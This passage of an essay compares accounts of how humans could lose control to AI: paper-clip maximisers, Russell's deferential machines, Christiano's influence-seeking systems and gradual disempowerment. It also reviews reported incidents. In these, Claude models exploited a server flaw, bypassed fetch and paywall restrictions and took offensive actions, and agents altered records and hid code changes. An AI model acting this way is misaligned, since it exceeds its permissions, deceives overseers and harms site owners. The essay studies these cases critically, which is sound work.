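In the popular picture of losing control to AI, a machine escapes the people who built it. The models that hacked Hugging Face fit this picture better than they fit Christian's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the popular picture its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who doubts his argument, breaks it into two theses in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* One is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could have a stupid or horrible aim. The other is that a machine is more likely to achieve any aim if it survives, improves itself and acquires resources. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible takes all the world's resources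 to do it, and humanity dies out.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) add that developers wouldn't get to choose an AI's goal. Developers train AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes but led to people who invented contraception. They expect a superintelligence to end up with equally unexpected goals and to kill everyone in pursuit of them, so they want an international agreement that stops anyone from building one.

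On this account, a more accurate model of the world makes the machine more dangerous, because it helps the machine achieve its goals. The machine might understand exactly what people want but have no reason to act on it.

### A machine that is too sure of its orders

Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), blames the standard way of building AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it as if nothing else mattered. A very competent machine and an incomplete objective are enough for a disaster. The town lost its clean air in the same way, but the machine would be a far stronger optimiser than a town official. Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want and treat people's behaviour as evidence about it.

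The uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 70% chance of doing you 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing you 10 units of harm. Going ahead is worth 4 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10). If the machine lets you decide, and you always judge correctly, you stop the plan only when it would do harm, and the average rises to 7.

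But people make mistakes. With these payoffs, leaving the decision to you is better only if your chance of being right is higher than the machine's confidence in its plan. You'd have to be right more than 70% of the time here, and more than 95% if the machine were 95% sure. A better-informed machine therefore has less reason to defer to you. That is fine if it has estimated both its own reliability and yours correctly, but the machine in the steak example got yours wrong.

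Christian likes this approach but called it "a bit of a tightrope act" in an interview (Wiblin and Harris). For example, if a driver reaching for a drink bumps the button that turns off the autopilot, the car should probably ignore the command.

### Losing control without a takeover

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who worked on the backflip experiment, expects a slower failure. He argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning makes it much easier to reach goals that people can measure quickly, but helps less with goals they can't. For example, it is easier to persuade someone of something than to help them find out whether it's true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Police could eventually make people feel safe by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures.

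People would fix these proxies for a while, until the system became too complicated to fix without more machines that pursue measurable goals of their own. Meanwhile, many people would be getting richer, so even well-informed people might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

The second half of Christiano's story does involve agents. Training might produce systems that seek influence, since behaving well during training is a good way to gain it. After a shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack, these systems might stop cooperating. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

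*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI system does what its owner asked. In its account, societies serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI replaces most human work, every state could end up in that position.

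Their proposals include measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They admit that limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power, though a society in that much trouble might not be able to sustain that progress.

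| Account | What causes the loss | Does it need an agent? | Would more accurate models help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom; Yudkowsky and Soares | A very capable machine has goals that people don't share | Yes | No, they would make the machine more capable | Get its goals right first, or don't build it |
| Russell | A machine pursues an incomplete objective | Yes | Yes, if they describe what people want and the machine stays open to correction | Machines that are unsure and defer to people |
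| Christiano | Measurable goals win out over others, and some systems may seek influence | Only in the second half | Only if they capture what is hard to measure | AI that tries to do what people intend |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop depending on people | No | Not by themselves | Protect people's economic and political influence |
| Christian | People give authority to a simplified model, which reshapes the world | No | Partly | Models that learn what people want, and that people can inspect and change |

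Christian's warning is closest to the first half of Christiano's story, in which simple measures gradually replace what people care about. It also resembles the account by Kulveit and colleagues, because neither requires a machine that plots against anyone. But Christian's warning also applies fully to a town that still depends on people, who hold every job and every vote, if its human officials follow a bad points table exactly.

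AI systems could run the town with a perfect model of what the residents want and still have no reason to provide it, if the town no longer needed the residents' work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this danger, but Christian doesn't. They can also answer Wiblin's objection about conflicting interests more easily than Christian can, because competition drives the loss of control in their account.

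### What Christian expected in 2021

In the interview, Wiblin listed several views he associated with MIRI: that AI's abilities might increase very rapidly, that nobody could make current approaches safe as they became more powerful, and that superhuman AI might transform the world quickly instead of blending in. Christian said he shared none of them. He expected a "slow takeoff" through systems much like existing ones, and thought the evidence so far suggested that people could align those. Of the interviewees, he felt closest to Amodei in overall view. But he thought MIRI's 20 or 30 staff were too few, and said he'd rest easier if several hundred people were working on the futures it feared.

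He was also less worried, "for now", about AI that deceives people than about AI that bullshits. To lie, you need some idea of what is true and what the other person believes, whereas a bullshitter says whatever works. Christian's example was a robot that OpenAI was training to move an object to a certain point in space. The robot moved it to a place that looked right only from the camera's angle, because nothing in its training had distinguished that place from the correct one. He expected a "long slog" through problems like this before deception became a concern.

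Many recent incidents do look like models doing whatever works. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own page-fetching tool. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

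In September, Anthropic had assessed more serious incidents from cybersecurity exercises. Claude was only trying to solve the exercises and never tried to hide what it had done. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation wasn't a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

Other evidence looks more like deception. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. These studies show that such behaviour happens, but not how common it is. Christian was right that bullshit would be a problem first and that advanced AI would look like a continuation of existing systems. But that first stage was shorter than he seems to have expected, as researchers were studying deceptive agents within about five years.

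### Critics on both sides

In *Book review*, Peter McCluskey objects that most writers who focus on existing AI miss how large a catastrophe could come from AI smart enough to subjugate us. He expected Christian's book to have this fault but mostly decided that it didn't, because it nudges readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are a small part of a much larger problem. However, he found it hard to tell how serious Christian thought the threat was.

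The objection is stronger against the warning in the conclusion. A legislature can repeal a parole score, and the score can't do anything to stop it. The police in the earlier example could discover their mistake with a week of coin tosses, but an agent that benefited from the mistake might rig the coin. Calling both cases "losing control to models" makes it easy to miss whether the error can be undone.

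Mitchell makes the opposite complaint, that the superintelligence in these stories is itself a bad model. It beats people at every mental task, yet it lacks common sense and has no goal until somebody inserts one. In humans, intelligence is bound up with goals, values and a social environment, and Mitchell says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports separating them. She also thinks Christian underestimates how much harder it is to teach kindness than a backflip. Even truthfulness has exceptions, since we sometimes want an assistant to protect someone's privacy or avoid insulting them.

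Christian might agree with some of this. He told Wiblin that the field could stop using thought experiments like the paper-clip maximiser because it now had plenty of real catastrophes to point to.

Part of Mitchell's case is out of date. She wrote in 2022 that getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts was still AI's most important open problem, but agents have since become good at understanding instructions. Some of them still cheat, which lends a little support to Bostrom's first thesis. But Claude tried to stop the task in some of the cybersecurity incidents, which you wouldn't expect from a single-minded maximiser.

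### Whether richer models shrink the danger

Other things being equal, a car whose model includes jaywalking is safer than one whose model doesn't. But people tend to check a good model less than a bad one, so the better model may not make the car safer overall.

Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and the people using it catch half of its errors, leaving uncaught errors in 5% of cases. A better model is wrong in only 6% of cases, but people trust it more and catch only a tenth of its errors, so uncaught errors rise slightly, to 5.4% of cases. Complacency can therefore cancel out a small gain in accuracy. It can't cancel out a large one, because a model that was wrong in only 4% of cases would be an improvement even if nobody checked it.

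There is some evidence that people do become complacent. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse AI, apparently because they put in less effort.

People may also lose the ability to check. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The drop is worrying, although this wasn't a randomised experiment, so something else may have changed too.

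A widely trusted model also removes the chance to compare different decisions. Someone can compare the results of 20 judges who make different mistakes, but if all 20 follow the same model, they make the same mistake, and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

According to McCluskey's review, Christian suggests one remedy, a regulation that would let users see and alter any model of their preferences, so that a recovering alcoholic could turn off ads for alcohol. McCluskey objects that Facebook would have to dumb down its system to comply. He wants Facebook to stop showing him foods with eggs that aren't labelled as pasture-raised, and thinks more sophisticated AI would handle such requests better than regulation. Both have a point, because a model simple enough for users to edit leaves more out, but omissions are harder to notice in a richer model, as they are in reward models.

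Richer models probably reduce the danger when something outside the model reveals its errors. A car company finds out when its car hits a jaywalker, however much it trusts the software. But richer models may well increase the danger when a model's own decisions shape the records, as with police patrols, or when the question is what people ought to value. In those cases a person's doubt may be the only check, and people are less likely to doubt a better model.

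### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how far this deference should go. Citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this handover to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

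Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, although he also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", which he noted could derive from human values. Even so, this would amount to a reward function for people, who would have good reason to become whatever it rewarded, and that is very close to what Christian fears.

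An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke against a handover without naming Anthropic.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that his post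 didn't address his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but Christian's warning is mostly about tasks. A bail score only completes a task, yet it helps decide who goes to jail. A self-driving car also affects where people can safely cross the road. Together, enough completed tasks could govern people in ways nobody voted for. Rivals who promise human control face a similar problem, because a judge who approves every recommendation has only formal control.

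Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described another way people could lose control in a Harvard lecture in October. He said the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people hold this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If the companies building AI act on that prediction, they could help make it true.

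On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits might help against the machines that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear, but they would do nothing about a simple model such as a parole score with six parameters.
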